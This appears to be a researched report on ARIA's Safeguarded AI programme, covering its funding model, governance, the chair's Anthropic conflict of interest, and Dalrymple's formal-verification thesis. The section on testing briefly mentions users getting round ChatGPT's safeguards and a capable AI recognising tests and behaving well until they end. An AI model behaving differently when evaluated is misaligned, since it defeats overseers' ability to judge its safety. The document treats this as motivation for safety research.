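# The single programme director model in ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

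## ARIA, the ARPA model and the Safeguarded AI programme

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is a public body that funds scientific research in the United Kingdom. It appoints a small number of scientists and engineers as programme directors for a few years each, and lets each one decide what to try to achieve with a budget of tens of millions of pounds. Most public funders instead ask scientists for proposals and pay for the best ones.

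Safeguarded AI, one of the programmes that came out of this arrangement, has £59 million in funding, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme page. The idea came from David Dalrymple, a software engineer and AI safety researcher who goes by "davidad". He argued that people could make powerful AI safe by writing mathematical models of the world and having a computer check proofs about how an AI system would behave in it. Dalrymple took up his post in autumn 2023. By the summer of 2026, ARIA had cancelled one of the programme's three parts, and Dalrymple had handed over to a colleague, Nora Ammann, who had published a new plan. The programme is therefore a useful case for studying what a research funder gains by backing one person's coherent plan, and what it loses if that person is wrong.

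### The ARPA model

The US Department of Defense set up the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) in 1958, a few months after the Soviet Union put Sputnik into orbit. The agency later added "Defense" to its name and became DARPA. It has no laboratories of its own. Programme managers join for a few years and have wide discretion to choose a technical goal and pay universities and companies to work towards it. This way of funding research is known as "the ARPA model".

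ARPA's reputation rests on some famous results. The UK government's policy paper *Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA)* (2021), which set out the case for a British version, credits ARPA with ARPANET (the network that grew into the internet), a precursor of GPS, the first weather satellite and the speech recognition behind Apple's Siri. Ministers who wanted to copy the agency chose these examples, and they did not say how many of its programmes failed. The US government had already built ARPA-style agencies for energy, homeland security and intelligence, and Japan and Germany had their own variants.

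A research council instead starts with projects that researchers propose. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main British public funder, includes seven such councils. In a typical council competition, a researcher submits a proposal, other specialists in the field score it, a panel ranks the applications, and the council funds them from the top of the list until the money runs out. Nobody has to consider whether the winning projects contribute to a shared goal, and for much of science there is no reason why they should. Having several reviewers also gives some protection against any one reviewer's blind spots.

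An ARPA-style manager starts from the goal and works back to the projects. The manager rejects even an excellent proposal if it does nothing for the goal, but may give plenty of money to a dull one that fills a gap. The manager also stays involved after the award. The UK government expected ARIA's managers to visit the teams they fund every week or every month, stop work that was going badly and move the money elsewhere, much as a product manager in an industrial firm would. The government left open whether they would use peer review.

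The policy paper gave the invented example of an industrial engineer with an idea for a personal flying vehicle. Within weeks of applying, she gets £50,000 to develop the idea over three months. If the agency likes the result, it hires her and gives her £20 million to spend over five years. She pays for research on lightweight materials at Glasgow, Oxford and MIT, for fuel engineering by mixed groups of academics and companies, and for consultants to study what the transport market might look like in 2050. The Glasgow work has to be something the vehicle needs, but nobody ranks it against a rival proposal on an unrelated subject. This makes the programme coherent, but it also means the engineer's blind spots affect every project she funds. If personal flying vehicles are a bad idea, the programme will have failed, though the materials research may still be useful to somebody.

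### Why Britain set up ARIA

The government committed £800 million to a British ARPA in the Budget of March 2020 and a year later published its reasoning, which was mostly a complaint about process. Researchers had told ministers that extra layers of approval and review, however well meant, could stifle scientists. The government's ordinary rules for large projects made things worse because they require a specified budget, rigid objectives and a forecast of the economic impact well before work starts, which speculative research projects usually can't provide. Ministers also took the recent success of the Vaccine Taskforce as evidence that public bodies could decide and spend quickly.

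The government considered putting the new agency inside UKRI, which had the expertise and economies of scale, but decided against it because it wanted ARIA to fund research in ways that UKRI's governance arrangements did not permit. It also acknowledged that most of ARIA's programmes might fail to reach their ambitious aims, and that the few successes would have to justify the rest. By that reasoning, one disappointing programme is weak evidence about the agency as a whole. Accepting frequent failure also makes it harder to tell whether a programme failed because of a bad decision or was a reasonable risk that did not succeed.

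DARPA's work is broadly tied to the aims of the US Department of Defense, which is also a very large potential customer. ARIA has no single such customer, and ministers do not set its research focus. In ARIA's *Annual Report and Accounts 2024–25* (2025), Matt Clifford, writing as the agency's chair, said that the route to scale for its programmes was scientific entrepreneurship, not public procurement. An ARIA director therefore has to think about who will take up a result as well as how to get one.

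Parliament passed the Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act in 2022, and the government launched the agency in January 2023 with an initial allocation of about £800 million. ARIA spent £7.9 million in the year to March 2024 and £30.7 million the following year. As the early programmes moved into full delivery, spending rose to £152.3 million in the year to March 2026, against a limit of £183.9 million, according to ARIA's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–26* (2026). By then the agency had 86 staff, 15 approved programmes and £514.1 million in active research agreements.

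The present budget is larger. DSIT (2025), the science department that sponsors ARIA, plans to give it £220 million in 2026–27, rising to £400 million in 2029–30, for a total of £1.22 billion over the four years. The department treats these figures as a guide and says it will look for chances to increase them. UKRI should get £38.6 billion over the same period, so ARIA will receive about three pence for every pound that goes to UKRI. Britain has therefore set aside only a small part of its research budget to try replacing peer review with the judgment of individuals.

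### How a person's idea becomes a programme

ARIA's *Introducing our Programme Directors* (2023) describes how the agency found its first directors. The first question on the application form was what bold scientific or technical advance the applicant would pursue with up to £50 million. Nearly 400 people applied and ARIA chose eight, two of whom were to share a directorship. The eight included Dalrymple, who came from a research fellowship in AI safety at Oxford and had previously co-invented the cryptocurrency Filecoin and worked as an engineer at Twitter.

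ARIA appoints each programme director for a fixed term to define, fund and steer a research programme. The usual term is three years, with a possible extension of two (ARIA, *Term-limited by design*, 2026). Candidates do not need a finished plan. Kathleen Fisher, a former DARPA manager who became ARIA's chief executive in February 2026, told applicants that year that imagination and judgment mattered more. Some of the first directors had already settled on the core insight for a programme when they joined, while others expected to find one by talking to people in the field.

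A new director begins by defining an opportunity space, ARIA's name for the broad area in which the director will look for a programme. ARIA's *How we work* requires the area to matter a great deal to society, to be underexplored for its importance, and to be at a point where new people or money could change what is possible. The original space for Safeguarded AI was "Mathematics for Safe AI", and Ammann's new thesis of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, still placed the programme there. ARIA now lists it under "Trust Everything, Everywhere", a space that belongs to another director, Alex Obadia, so the same programme may appear under either name.

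Within the space, the director writes a public programme thesis that sets out what the programme will try to show, why it matters, and how the director will spend the money. ARIA wants each programme to aim at a capability that would change people's view of what is possible or valuable, could bring very large social and economic returns, and probably would not appear without ARIA's help. It publishes the director's thinking and asks for comments before it considers a budget. The first seven programmes came to £471 million, an average of about £67 million each, so Safeguarded AI is slightly smaller than average.

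ARIA then distributes the money through calls, also termed solicitations, which are public invitations to apply for funds to do a particular kind of work. In its *Safeguarded AI* cybersecurity call, for example, ARIA asked for teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs of its main security properties, using AI to do much of the proving. For this call, ARIA takes applications at any time, reviews them every quarter, and has the successful applicants work in eight-week cycles. A funded team, which ARIA calls a "Creator", can be a PhD student, a start-up or a large organisation. ARIA supports more than 200 of them across all its programmes.

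Directors can also give small grants outside the programme to people whose ideas belong in the opportunity space but don't fit the plan. ARIA calls these grants opportunity seeds, and they go up to £500,000, according to ITPro's *What is the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA)?*.

Dalrymple's thesis divided Safeguarded AI into three areas. The tooling area, which the thesis called "scaffolding", was to produce the software in which people write models and check proofs. The machine-learning area was to develop AI systems that could use this software, and the applications area was to try the whole approach on real problems such as supply chains. ARIA also numbers the areas, but "TA2" means machine learning in the first thesis and applications in the second, because Ammann renumbered the list after ARIA cancelled the machine-learning area.

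### Formal verification

Both versions of the programme depend on formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system meets a precisely written requirement, called the specification, in every case the specification covers. A tester tries only some of those cases and relies on the others being similar.

A very small example is a program that computes the absolute value of a whole number x. It returns x if x is zero or more, and −x otherwise. The specification is that the program never returns a negative number. The proof has two cases. If x is zero or more, the program returns x, which is not negative. If x is below zero, it returns −x, which is above zero. Every whole number falls under one of these cases, so the proof covers infinitely many inputs in two lines.

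The program can still fail on a real computer. Many languages store whole numbers in 32 bits, so they range from −2,147,483,648 to 2,147,483,647, and the lowest number has no positive counterpart. In Java, negating it gives the same number back, so its "absolute value" comes out as −2,147,483,648. A tester who tried a million random inputs would have about one chance in 4,300 of hitting this one. A proof tool that works with 32-bit numbers would reject the proof because its second case fails, but a tool that works with ideal whole numbers would correctly accept it, and the program would still have the bug.

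A proof applies to a model of the system, so it is only as reliable as the model. For integer arithmetic, the model is a short list of rules, and engineers can get it exactly right. For an electricity grid or a drug supply chain, somebody has to write down how the system behaves, including the parts that nobody understands well. Most of the argument about Dalrymple's thesis is about whether people can do this well enough.

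Proofs are attractive for AI safety because they are much easier to check than to find. Finding a proof can take years of skilled work, but a program small enough for people to inspect line by line can check it mechanically. An untrusted AI system can therefore write the proof, and people need to trust only the checker, the model and the specification.

Engineers have already done this for real software. Ammann points to HACMS, a DARPA programme that Fisher created when she worked there. Its teams used formally verified components, such as the seL4 operating-system core, on real vehicles including a manned helicopter, and those components held up when hired attackers tried to break in. But the effort of proving has historically scaled poorly with system size. Ammann is betting that AI can now do most of the proving.

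### Timeline of the programme

- **October 2023:** The first directors are in post, by the date in ARIA's *Our team*. Dalrymple is among them.
- **Early 2024:** Dalrymple publishes the first programme thesis.
- **Mid-2024:** Work on the programme gets under way.
- **November 2025:** ARIA (2025) explains its decision to stop the machine-learning award shortly before applications close. The £18 million set aside for that area goes to tooling.
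- **Spring 2026:** Dalrymple becomes a technical adviser and Ammann takes over as director. She publishes the second thesis in May, with cybersecurity as the first application.
- **End of 2027:** The programme is due to finish.

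## Giving one person authority, and the checks on it

A programme director at ARIA has far more control over a research programme than anyone at a research council, but cannot spend the money alone. ARIA says the director designs the programme and the agency's leadership team decides whether to approve it, with advice from a panel of arm's-length experts. After a call for funding closes, the director and expert reviewers recommend which projects to fund, and the chief executive approves the awards. Ilan Gur, chief executive until early 2026, described himself as "the approver" when he explained one programme's awards to MPs at a House of Commons hearing (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2025).

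The table shows how the powers are divided. The rows for the minister and the board are based mainly on the ARIA Act 2022 and DSIT's *ARIA Framework Agreement*, which governs how ARIA deals with DSIT, its sponsoring department.

| Who | What they decide | What they cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Secretary of State (the minister) | Appoints the chair and most other non-executive board members; provides the grant; can give directions on national security grounds | Choose which research ARIA funds |
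| Board | Oversees performance, strategy and risk; the chair appoints the chief executive after consulting the other non-executives | Use its ethics committee to rule on individual projects |
| Chief executive | Approves programmes with the leadership team; approves awards; answers to Parliament for the money | Depart from the board's direction, except in very exceptional circumstances |
| Programme director | Chooses the area, writes the thesis, recommends projects, then redirects or stops them | Launch a programme or make an award without approval |
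| Outside reviewers | Advise on proposed programmes; recommend projects alongside the director | Approve or veto anything |

The programme director therefore needs other people's agreement, but they are always agreeing to something the director wrote. ARIA's leaders can refuse a programme, though the process gives them no rival plan for the same field to compare it with. Project reviewers have even less freedom to object, because one of their criteria is how well a proposal fits the programme's goals. Even a reviewer who thinks the thesis is mistaken has to say which proposals would serve it best. The panel that advises ARIA's leaders before they commit the money is the outside group best placed to catch a bad thesis, but it has no power to stop a programme.

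Directors have more freedom once projects are running. Every quarter they review whether each team is still on track to help the programme and is working as hard as they expect. Gur told MPs that Suraj Bramhavar, who directs ARIA's Scaling Compute programme, decided within six months that two of the projects he had funded were not what he had thought, and moved to close them. This power is useful if the director's plan is sound, but a director whose plan is wrong will still judge teams by how much they contribute to it, and may close the project that would have revealed the mistake.

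MPs wanted to know whether anyone outside this chain could stop a project. The hardest case was ARIA's climate cooling programme, which has an additional oversight committee of international experts. The committee reviewed every proposal ARIA was recommending for funding and advised Gur. Its members can ask for any information about the projects and publish their concerns at any time without permission. Allison Gardner, a Labour MP, asked whether they could say "stop". Gur said they could not, and that he wanted it that way. He argued that a committee with a veto would have to be cautious and would settle on the lowest common denominator, so ARIA would fund a narrower range of research. Gardner replied that people in AI ethics think there should be a definite point at which somebody decides whether to go ahead.

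Gur's argument works well for research that looks strange but harms nobody if it fails. It is weaker for research that could itself do damage, where ARIA relies on the threat of public criticism. That threat works best on subjects that already worry people, such as climate cooling. A technical error in a thesis about mathematical proofs may never attract public criticism.

### Recruiting directors for a fixed term

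ARIA recruits its directors in cohorts. The first arrived in 2023 and the second in April 2025, and the third will start in May 2027. ARIA asked applicants for deep scientific or technical expertise and a vision of the future they wanted to build (Fisher, 2026). Applications closed on 28 September 2026, ARIA scheduled online interviews for October and November, and the finalists are due to attend in person on 10 December.

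ARIA can also pay well by public-sector standards. In September 2022 the Chancellor allowed it, for ten years, to exceed the Treasury's approval thresholds for senior pay in 24 posts. Twenty of those posts are for programme managers, scientific staff or heads of unit.

Gur's example of a successful applicant was Nathan Wolfe, a virologist who moved to Britain from Stanford with his family. Wolfe believed that engineering the energetics of living things could become as important an industry as genetic engineering, and he told ARIA that he could think of no other agency that would let him shape that vision. ARIA wants people who have a large idea that the existing system is unlikely to fund, but who will give it up if it turns out to be wrong. These two qualities do not obviously go together. Gur said that Ant Rowstron, who had just joined ARIA from Microsoft, was struck by how ready the directors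 were to adapt their ideas. This is weak evidence, because it is second-hand and comes from the head of the agency, but it shows that ARIA's managers know about the problem.

Dalrymple directed Safeguarded AI on his own, but two people can share the post. Sarah Bohndiek and Gemma Bale, two of the first eight directors, shared a programme on optics for planetary and human health, according to Cancer Research UK Cambridge Institute's *Prof Sarah Bohndiek appointed as a Founding Programme Director of ARIA*. ARIA still accepts joint applications. A co-director can object to a thesis while it is still a draft, and has an equal standing that no outside reviewer has.

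ARIA says it limits directors to three years, or five with an extension, mostly to create urgency. Fisher found at DARPA that a deadline made people more ambitious and decisive, and ARIA's managers think it pushes directors to cut projects that are not working. Turnover also brings in new people and ideas, and Pippy James, the deputy chief executive, calls stasis "the enemy of ARIA". A fixed term also makes it easier for working scientists to leave their careers for a while and then return.

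Gur gave MPs a different reason for limiting a director's term, probably the strongest one for a programme about AI. A thesis at the frontier of a field is likely to be partly out of date within three to five years because the world will have changed. If the director's standing depends on the thesis, it helps to have a set date for somebody else to take over.

Gardner, who has worked as a scientist, objected that a difficult experiment may take three years just to get going. A team could then lose its funding just as its apparatus started working, and spend its time looking for money instead of doing research. Gur accepted that this was a tension. He said he did not expect a single programme to solve a whole problem, and that a successful one might lead to a second and even a third. Matt Clifford, then the agency's chair, added that ARIA was trying to avoid the opposite danger of a field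 coming to depend on one funder.

The limit also reduces the harm a bad appointment can do, but only partly, because directors make their biggest choices early, when they write the thesis and pick the teams, and their successors inherit the results. Ammann took over Safeguarded AI with the teams already at work and less than two years of the programme left.

### Freedom from ministers, and what remains

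The Secretary of State appoints ARIA's chair and funds the agency but, unusually, has no general power to direct it. BEIS's *Agreement on the Independence of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA)* notes that ministers do have such a power over UKRI. In it, the four governments of the United Kingdom promised to keep their own involvement to a minimum. BEIS, the business department, was ARIA's first sponsor. DSIT took over in 2023, and by September 2026 the sponsor was the new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST). While the ARIA bill was before Parliament, an MP asked what programme managers would consider when setting the agency's ambitions, in an exchange republished by the parliamentary tracking website Parallel Parliament. The government answered that it would set no specific criteria for programme managers' goals.

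The case for this freedom is that people with technical knowledge should choose the research, and that a minister who could intervene would tend to favour safe or popular projects. The objection is that an unelected director, whom voters cannot remove, can put tens of millions of pounds of public money behind a personal conviction. The freedom is also not fully secure, because the four governments described their agreement as a statement of political intent, which nobody can enforce in court, and the Act lets a minister attach conditions to the grant.

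So far the pressure on record has been mild. According to the government's page for DSIT's *Advanced Research and Invention Agency framework agreement* (2023), the government added a line in April 2023 saying that ARIA "will have regard" to whether its projects contribute to climate targets, while preserving ARIA's freedoms.

ARIA also has unusual permission to fail. The Act allows it to consider the large benefits that can come from tolerating a high risk of failure, either in research or in putting the results to use. Public bodies normally need higher approval for "novel, contentious or repercussive" spending, a Treasury phrase for unusual spending that might cause trouble or set a costly precedent. Under the framework agreement, novel or contentious research does not count as such spending when ARIA funds it. ARIA also needed Treasury approval for only one business case to cover its whole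 first multi-year settlement, so Dalrymple did not need the Treasury to accept a forecast of what mathematical models of the world would be worth. This permission covers only research risk, and ARIA must be as careful as any other public body about the law, its operations and the information it holds.

Gardner supported this tolerance but asked how a director decides that a project has failed. Gur said that ARIA rates projects red, amber or green and celebrates the reds because they mean somebody has learned something. This is a sensible way to find failing projects, but it would not necessarily reveal a failing programme, since every team could meet its targets while the programme's thesis was wrong. The board has to look out for that, and it has two duties that can conflict. Clifford wrote in ARIA's 2025–26 annual report that one of the board's most important jobs was to maintain the agency's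 appetite for risk while scrutinising how and why it spends its money.

Ministers also cannot make regulations to dissolve ARIA in the first ten years after the Act. This protection helps with recruitment, because few scientists would leave a good post for an agency that the next government might abolish. The first scheduled formal review is in 2032, and the department needs ARIA's agreement to hold one earlier, so three directors could serve full terms in succession before anyone has to review the agency formally. The budget is less secure. Parliament votes the money each year, so a hostile government could cut ARIA's grant without dissolving it.

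The freedom that most affects outsiders is ARIA's exemption from the Freedom of Information Act 2000, which lets anyone ask a public body for the information it holds. The exemption is defended on the grounds that requests take up a small agency's time, although DARPA has to answer them under the equivalent American law. People can still ask the sponsoring department about ARIA, and the department may release whatever it holds, but ARIA does not have to supply anything to help it answer. The monthly returns ARIA sends the department mainly cover cash and spending, so a record of why a director preferred one team to another would probably never leave the agency.

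ARIA must publish who receives programme money (unless national security prevents it), how the money is divided between regions, and its larger operating costs. It must also obey the Environmental Information Regulations, which cover access to environmental information. An outsider therefore has a better chance of getting documents about an outdoor climate experiment than about a programme of mathematics and software like Safeguarded AI.

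When Gardner asked how ARIA reassured the public about transparency, Gur said that its exemption from freedom of information law was "not a mandate to operate in secret". Directors publish their theses and ask for comments, which is more than many funders do. But Gur presented this openness as ARIA's choice, and future leaders could choose differently. It also covers plans better than the decisions that follow, since the public can read Dalrymple's plan but has no right to see the advice ARIA's leaders received before they approved it.

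Auditors have much better access. The Comptroller and Auditor General, who heads the National Audit Office, certifies ARIA's accounts each year and can investigate whether the agency has used its money well, including by examining documents held by the teams it funds. The chief executive is personally responsible for the proper use of the money and must refuse any instruction from the board that would breach that duty. The chief executive also gives evidence about ARIA, when asked, to the Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending for the House of Commons. The programme director has no equivalent duty. The best reason for the chief executive to take the approval of awards seriously is that he or she may have to defend them in public.

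### The chair's job at Anthropic

In 2026 a conflict of interest involving ARIA's chair, Matt Clifford, tested the checks at the top of the agency. Clifford is an entrepreneur who had advised two governments on AI. Chemistry World's *Aria chair steps aside after conflict of interest concerns* reported that he became ARIA's first chair in July 2022. The government re-appointed him in September 2025, and his first full term ended in August 2026. The framework agreement requires the chair to ensure that ARIA has a robust policy on conflicts of interest, so Clifford was responsible for the rules that his own case would call into question.

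On 31 July 2026 officials learned that Clifford meant to take a job at Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude AI models. They assessed the conflict of interest under the code of conduct for board members of public bodies, and in August they agreed safeguards with the department's most senior civil servant that allowed Clifford to remain as chair. He would stay out of decisions that could benefit Anthropic, and other measures would stop the company from gaining from what he learned at ARIA. The science minister later gave this chronology in a letter to MPs (McDonald, 2026).

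Clifford's appointment as Anthropic's managing director of international affairs became public on 2 September. He was to deal with governments outside North America. ARIA was also an Anthropic customer and held a commercial licence with the company, as it did with other AI providers, according to The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job* (2026). Anthropic said that Clifford had played no part in the commercial discussions and could not see them, because ARIA's executives had handled them behind an "ethical wall" with outside lawyers.

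Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, called the arrangement "a clear conflict of interest" in a letter to the AI minister on 4 September (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). She pointed out that much of the research ARIA funds concerns AI or depends on it, and that ARIA's chair would now be lobbying for an AI company. She asked what assessment the government had made, how it would protect ARIA's independence and commercially valuable information, and whether any conflict could be too serious to manage by recusal.

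Clifford decided to resign two days later and announced it on 7 September, saying he did not want his new role to distract from ARIA's work. Jones (2026), in *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role*, reported that the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, had asked him to stay until 6 November while the government looked for a replacement.

The department wrote a second set of safeguards for those two months, and McDonald described them in much more detail than the first:

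- Clifford had to stay out of any discussion or decision that might shape the wider AI sector in a way that gave Anthropic a disproportionate benefit.
- He could not use information from ARIA, or his position there, to help Anthropic with its business, fundraising or public profile.
- ARIA could not agree any partnership with Anthropic.
- ARIA had to report to the department every fortnight on how it was using the safeguards.

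For two months, the ban on partnerships prevented ARIA, which has a large AI safety programme, from making a new agreement with one of the leading AI developers, even if one would have been useful. McDonald also asked officials to look for ways to improve how the department handles conflicts of interest. He did not directly answer Onwurah's question about whether some conflicts are too serious for recusal to resolve.

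At the start of December 2026, ARIA's board page listed six non-executive directors and no chair, although the text still gave the number as seven. The position of chair therefore appears to be vacant. This matters because the chair normally speaks for the board to the minister and would appoint the next chief executive.

Nobody has accused Clifford of doing anything improper, and neither Onwurah nor McDonald suggested that he had influenced an award. The department wrongly judged that recusal would be enough. Officials had about a month to consider the problem before it became public, and their solution lasted less than a week afterwards. The committee had no power to remove Clifford and its chair could only ask questions in public, but that proved sufficient.

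A simple ban on links with industry would be hard to apply at ARIA if it wants AI experts to oversee its work, because some of them will have jobs in AI. Max Jaderberg, another member of the board, is president of Isomorphic Labs, an Alphabet company that uses AI to discover drugs, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind is one of the agency's advisers.

The same difficulty is greater for programme directors, who come from the field they fund and are supposed to go back to it. The Clifford case is not evidence that any director has misused the position, but the remedy officials tried would work even less well for a director. A chair can leave the room for an item about AI companies and still do much of the job, because the board does not pick the projects. The director of an AI safety programme could make very few decisions if they had to stay out of every one that might affect a future employer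 in AI.

Directors' conflicts also get less outside attention. ARIA must have a conflicts policy for its staff, but ministers do not appoint the directors, and no department has to clear their next jobs as officials tried to clear Clifford's. MPs found out about Clifford because his hiring by Anthropic made the news. A director's smaller conflict, such as a past collaboration with an applicant, might never make the news, and nobody outside ARIA could use freedom of information law to force its disclosure.

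## Writing the thesis: AI made safe by formal models and proofs

Dalrymple published the first version of his thesis, *Safeguarded AI: Constructing Guaranteed Safety*, in February 2024, about four months after he took up his post at ARIA. Much of it is mathematics, but it starts from the ordinary complaint that developers decide whether an AI system is safe by testing it, which can't cover every case.

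### Why testing was not enough

Dalrymple had two kinds of test in mind, evaluations (or "evals") and red-teaming. In an evaluation, the tester asks the AI model a finite set of questions, samples its answers and estimates how often they are unsafe. If the rate is low enough, the developer releases the model. In red-teaming, skilled people try to provoke the worst behaviour they can, and the developer releases the model if they find nothing unsafe.

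A failure in either kind of test proves there is a problem. A clean result is much less informative, because users may phrase requests in ways that are not in Q. They can also build the model into software that calls it repeatedly, which multiplies the situations the tester would have had to try. Red-teamers can invent requests that a fixed list of questions lacks, but there are few of them and the work is slow.

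Three months later Dalrymple made the same case with 16 co-authors in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024). They pointed out that users got round ChatGPT's safety precautions within a day of its release, despite several months of testing. They also worried that a capable system might recognise a test and behave well until it was over, which more tests of the same kind would not reveal. They noted that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that better engineering theory had since cut the failure rate to under 0.4% per decade. Better materials and inspection presumably helped too, so the analogy is loose, but it illustrates what the researchers wanted for AI, which was a justified estimate of the failure rate before anyone relies on a system.

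Dalrymple wanted developers to establish the following:

For every C in I: P(the trajectory is unsafe, given that the AI system starts in C) ≤ p

Here C is one set of starting conditions in the AI system's environment, and the trajectory is everything that happens there afterwards. I is the family, possibly infinite, of all the starting conditions the designers consider plausible. P means probability, and p is the highest probability of an unsafe outcome that people have agreed to accept.

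Dalrymple's guarantee has to hold "for every" condition, so a single condition in which the system usually fails would be enough to block deployment. An eval can hide such a condition if it is rare, because an eval estimates an average over questions that somebody chose. Dalrymple thought very few researchers were working towards guarantees like this, because most considered them either impossible or too slow and costly to compete with ordinary AI.

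### The Open Agency Architecture

Dalrymple had worked out most of the plan before ARIA hired him. LessWrong's *Open Agency Architecture* page dates his first public draft, *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (davidad, 2022), to 20 December 2022. In it, he asked how people could use a very powerful AI system to end the period of greatest danger from AI without creating a worse danger. He later added a note that the ARIA thesis had largely replaced the draft.

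The name came from Eric Drexler, a researcher at Oxford. He observed that people building a factory or developing a drug separate the planning, the decisions, the work itself and the auditing. He argued against merging these roles into one opaque process. His "open agency" model describes the roles and how they relate, not the AI systems that fill them.

Dalrymple used this idea to separate three activities that a single neural network might otherwise do all at once: learning how the world works and what people want, planning, and acting in real time. His precedent was MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, which learns a model of a game and then plans inside it. His proposal depended on four claims:

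- **Scientific sufficiency:** people can train a world model that is accurate enough for the job and that they understand as well as they understand existing science.
- **Deontic sufficiency:** there is a list of conditions, all of them understandable to people, that would make a catastrophe very unlikely if the AI system met them all.
- **Model-checking feasibility:** AI can speed up the search for proofs enough to show that a powerful system keeps to those conditions.
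- **Time-bounded optimisation:** developers can train a system to work for a limited period and then stop, without entrenching itself.

The second claim is more modest than it may sound, because a safety specification might rule out the worst outcomes without describing everything that people value. *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* (Kolly and Segerie, 2023), which Dalrymple proofread, illustrates this with his example of noise. You can protect people's hearing by keeping the volume below 80 decibels, without understanding music.

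Dalrymple expected that if any of the four claims was false, people would find out before deployment, so the attempt would be "a flop rather than a catastrophe". That is a good argument for letting somebody try, since a flop would waste only money and time. But it depends on people noticing errors in the world model, which a proof checker cannot detect.

The 2022 plan was enormous. Kolly and Segerie compared the world model to a combination of Google Earth and two video games, and reported Dalrymple's view that it would still cost less than the Large Hadron Collider. They thought the plan was "heavily tied to the vision of its inventor", and listed his broad knowledge as a reason for hope. For a funder like ARIA, this was a reason to appoint him, but it also meant that few people could correct him. Kolly and Segerie repeated an estimate that only three people in the world fully understood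 the theory of uncertainty he wanted to use.

By 2024 Dalrymple had narrowed the first step to something a four-year programme might attempt. Teams would model only the parts of the world relevant to one task, such as running a power grid. He kept the larger ambition as the last stage of the plan.

### The guaranteed safe AI framework

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* presented Dalrymple's approach as one of a family of approaches. The paper began at the UK government's AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark realised how similar their research plans were. Ammann coordinated it with Ben Goldhaber. Kolly and Segerie's published timetable had called for a joint position paper with famous names on it, and this paper fits that description.

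The paper came out after the first version of the thesis, so Dalrymple could not have relied on it when he wrote that version. Its main use is that it defines the parts of the approach precisely:

- A policy, π, is the rule by which the AI system chooses its next action from what it has observed and done so far.
- A world model, m, takes a state of the world and an action, and gives a set of probability distributions over what could happen next and what the AI system would observe.
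- A safety specification, ψ, takes a policy and a world model and gives a number between 0 and 1, such as the probability that somebody comes to harm.
- A verifier, V, computes that number or finds limits for it.

An AI system is "guaranteed safe" if the verifier's answer falls in the range people have agreed to permit. The guarantee doesn't depend on how the developer trained the system or on anyone understanding its inner workings.

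The world model gives a set of distributions because there are two kinds of uncertainty. An engineer may have good records showing that a generator breaks down on one day in 200, but may know only that demand will fall between two limits, with no basis for calling one value more likely than another. Researchers call the first kind Bayesian uncertainty and the second Knightian. The verifier averages over the first and assumes the worst case for the second.

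Dalrymple and colleagues suggested handling human behaviour in the second way. Nobody can predict exactly what people will do, but a modeller can list what they might do and require the AI system to be safe in every case. If the list is too long, though, no useful system will pass.

Dalrymple and colleagues also graded the possible methods. World models run from level 0 to level 5. At level 0 there is no world model, at level 3 human experts have fully audited the model, and at level 4 engineers have formally derived it from physics. Level 5 also has no world model, because the specification has to hold in every possible world. Verifiers run from level 0 to level 10, and they wrote that strong guarantees need level 8 or above. A level 7 verifier's search for failures would eventually cover every input if it ran for ever, but an operator who stops it after a week does not know how much it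 has missed. A level 9 verifier proves an upper limit on the probability of failure.

In a later revision of the thesis, Dalrymple accepted verifiers from levels 7 to 9. He explained that he had widened the machine-learning area to include, besides proven bounds, estimates that become correct only with unlimited computing power, provided they also involved a search for the worst case. This was a concession, since the weakest method he now accepted fell below the level that he and his co-authors had set for a strong guarantee. The subtitle changed from "Constructing Guaranteed Safety" to "Constructing Safety by Design".

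### The gatekeeper, step by step

Dalrymple called his proposed workflow a "gatekeeper". In it, developers start with a frontier model, one of the most capable AI models available, and adapt copies of it for several jobs.

1. **People decide what counts as unsafe.** Groups with a stake in the outcome discuss risks and benefits with one of the adapted AI models, which turns their conclusions into proposed changes to the specification.
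2. **Experts and AI build the world model.** Scientists discuss their field with a second AI model, while others extract equations and measurements from papers and data. Every proposed change goes into a version-control system, where people review it as programmers review each other's code.
3. **Developers train the system they want to deploy.** The training resembles ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, but it also favours systems about which it is easy to prove things.
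4. **AI searches for a proof.** If it finds one, it produces a proof certificate.
5. **A small program checks the certificate.** Engineers have formally verified this checker too.
6. **The system goes into use only if the certificate passes.**

Dalrymple limited the AI models in the first two steps to roughly human ability. Those models influence what the proof will be about, so people must be able to understand their suggestions. The proof searcher and the deployed system could be far more capable than any person, because the checker would catch a false proof.

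A certificate can be much simpler than the system it describes. Suppose the AI finds a function B that assigns a number to every state of the modelled world. B is never negative, is at least 1 in every unsafe state, and is at most 1/10,000 at the start. From any state, the expected value of B at the next step is no higher than its current value. Then the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most 1/10,000.

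The same reasoning applies to a gambler who plays fair games, starts with one penny and cannot borrow. The gambler has at most one chance in 10,000 of ever reaching £100. Finding B for a complicated system may be extremely hard, but the checker only has to confirm the four conditions. Dalrymple hoped the programme's software would support several kinds of certificate, including this one, known as a supermartingale.

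For systems too complicated to verify completely in advance, the thesis includes a method that works during operation. Before each action, a fast verifier checks that a simple backup controller could very probably still bring everything to a safe state afterwards. If so, the action goes ahead. If the check fails or runs out of time, the backup takes over, and the check before the previous action has already shown that it can recover. Dalrymple also wanted software to compare incoming data with the world model, so that operators would learn when the proof's assumptions about the real world no longer held.

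### Defining harm

To show what a specification might look like, Dalrymple gave a formula for harm that an AI controller causes. In slightly simplified notation, with ω drawn at random from Ω, it is:

P[ ∃v ∈ V: Harmed(v) in World(S ↦ AIController, ω) ∧ ¬Harmed(v) in World(S ↦ DoNothing, ω) ] < 10⁻⁴

- ω is one complete way for all the unknowns to turn out, such as the weather and equipment faults, and Ω is the collection of all such ways.
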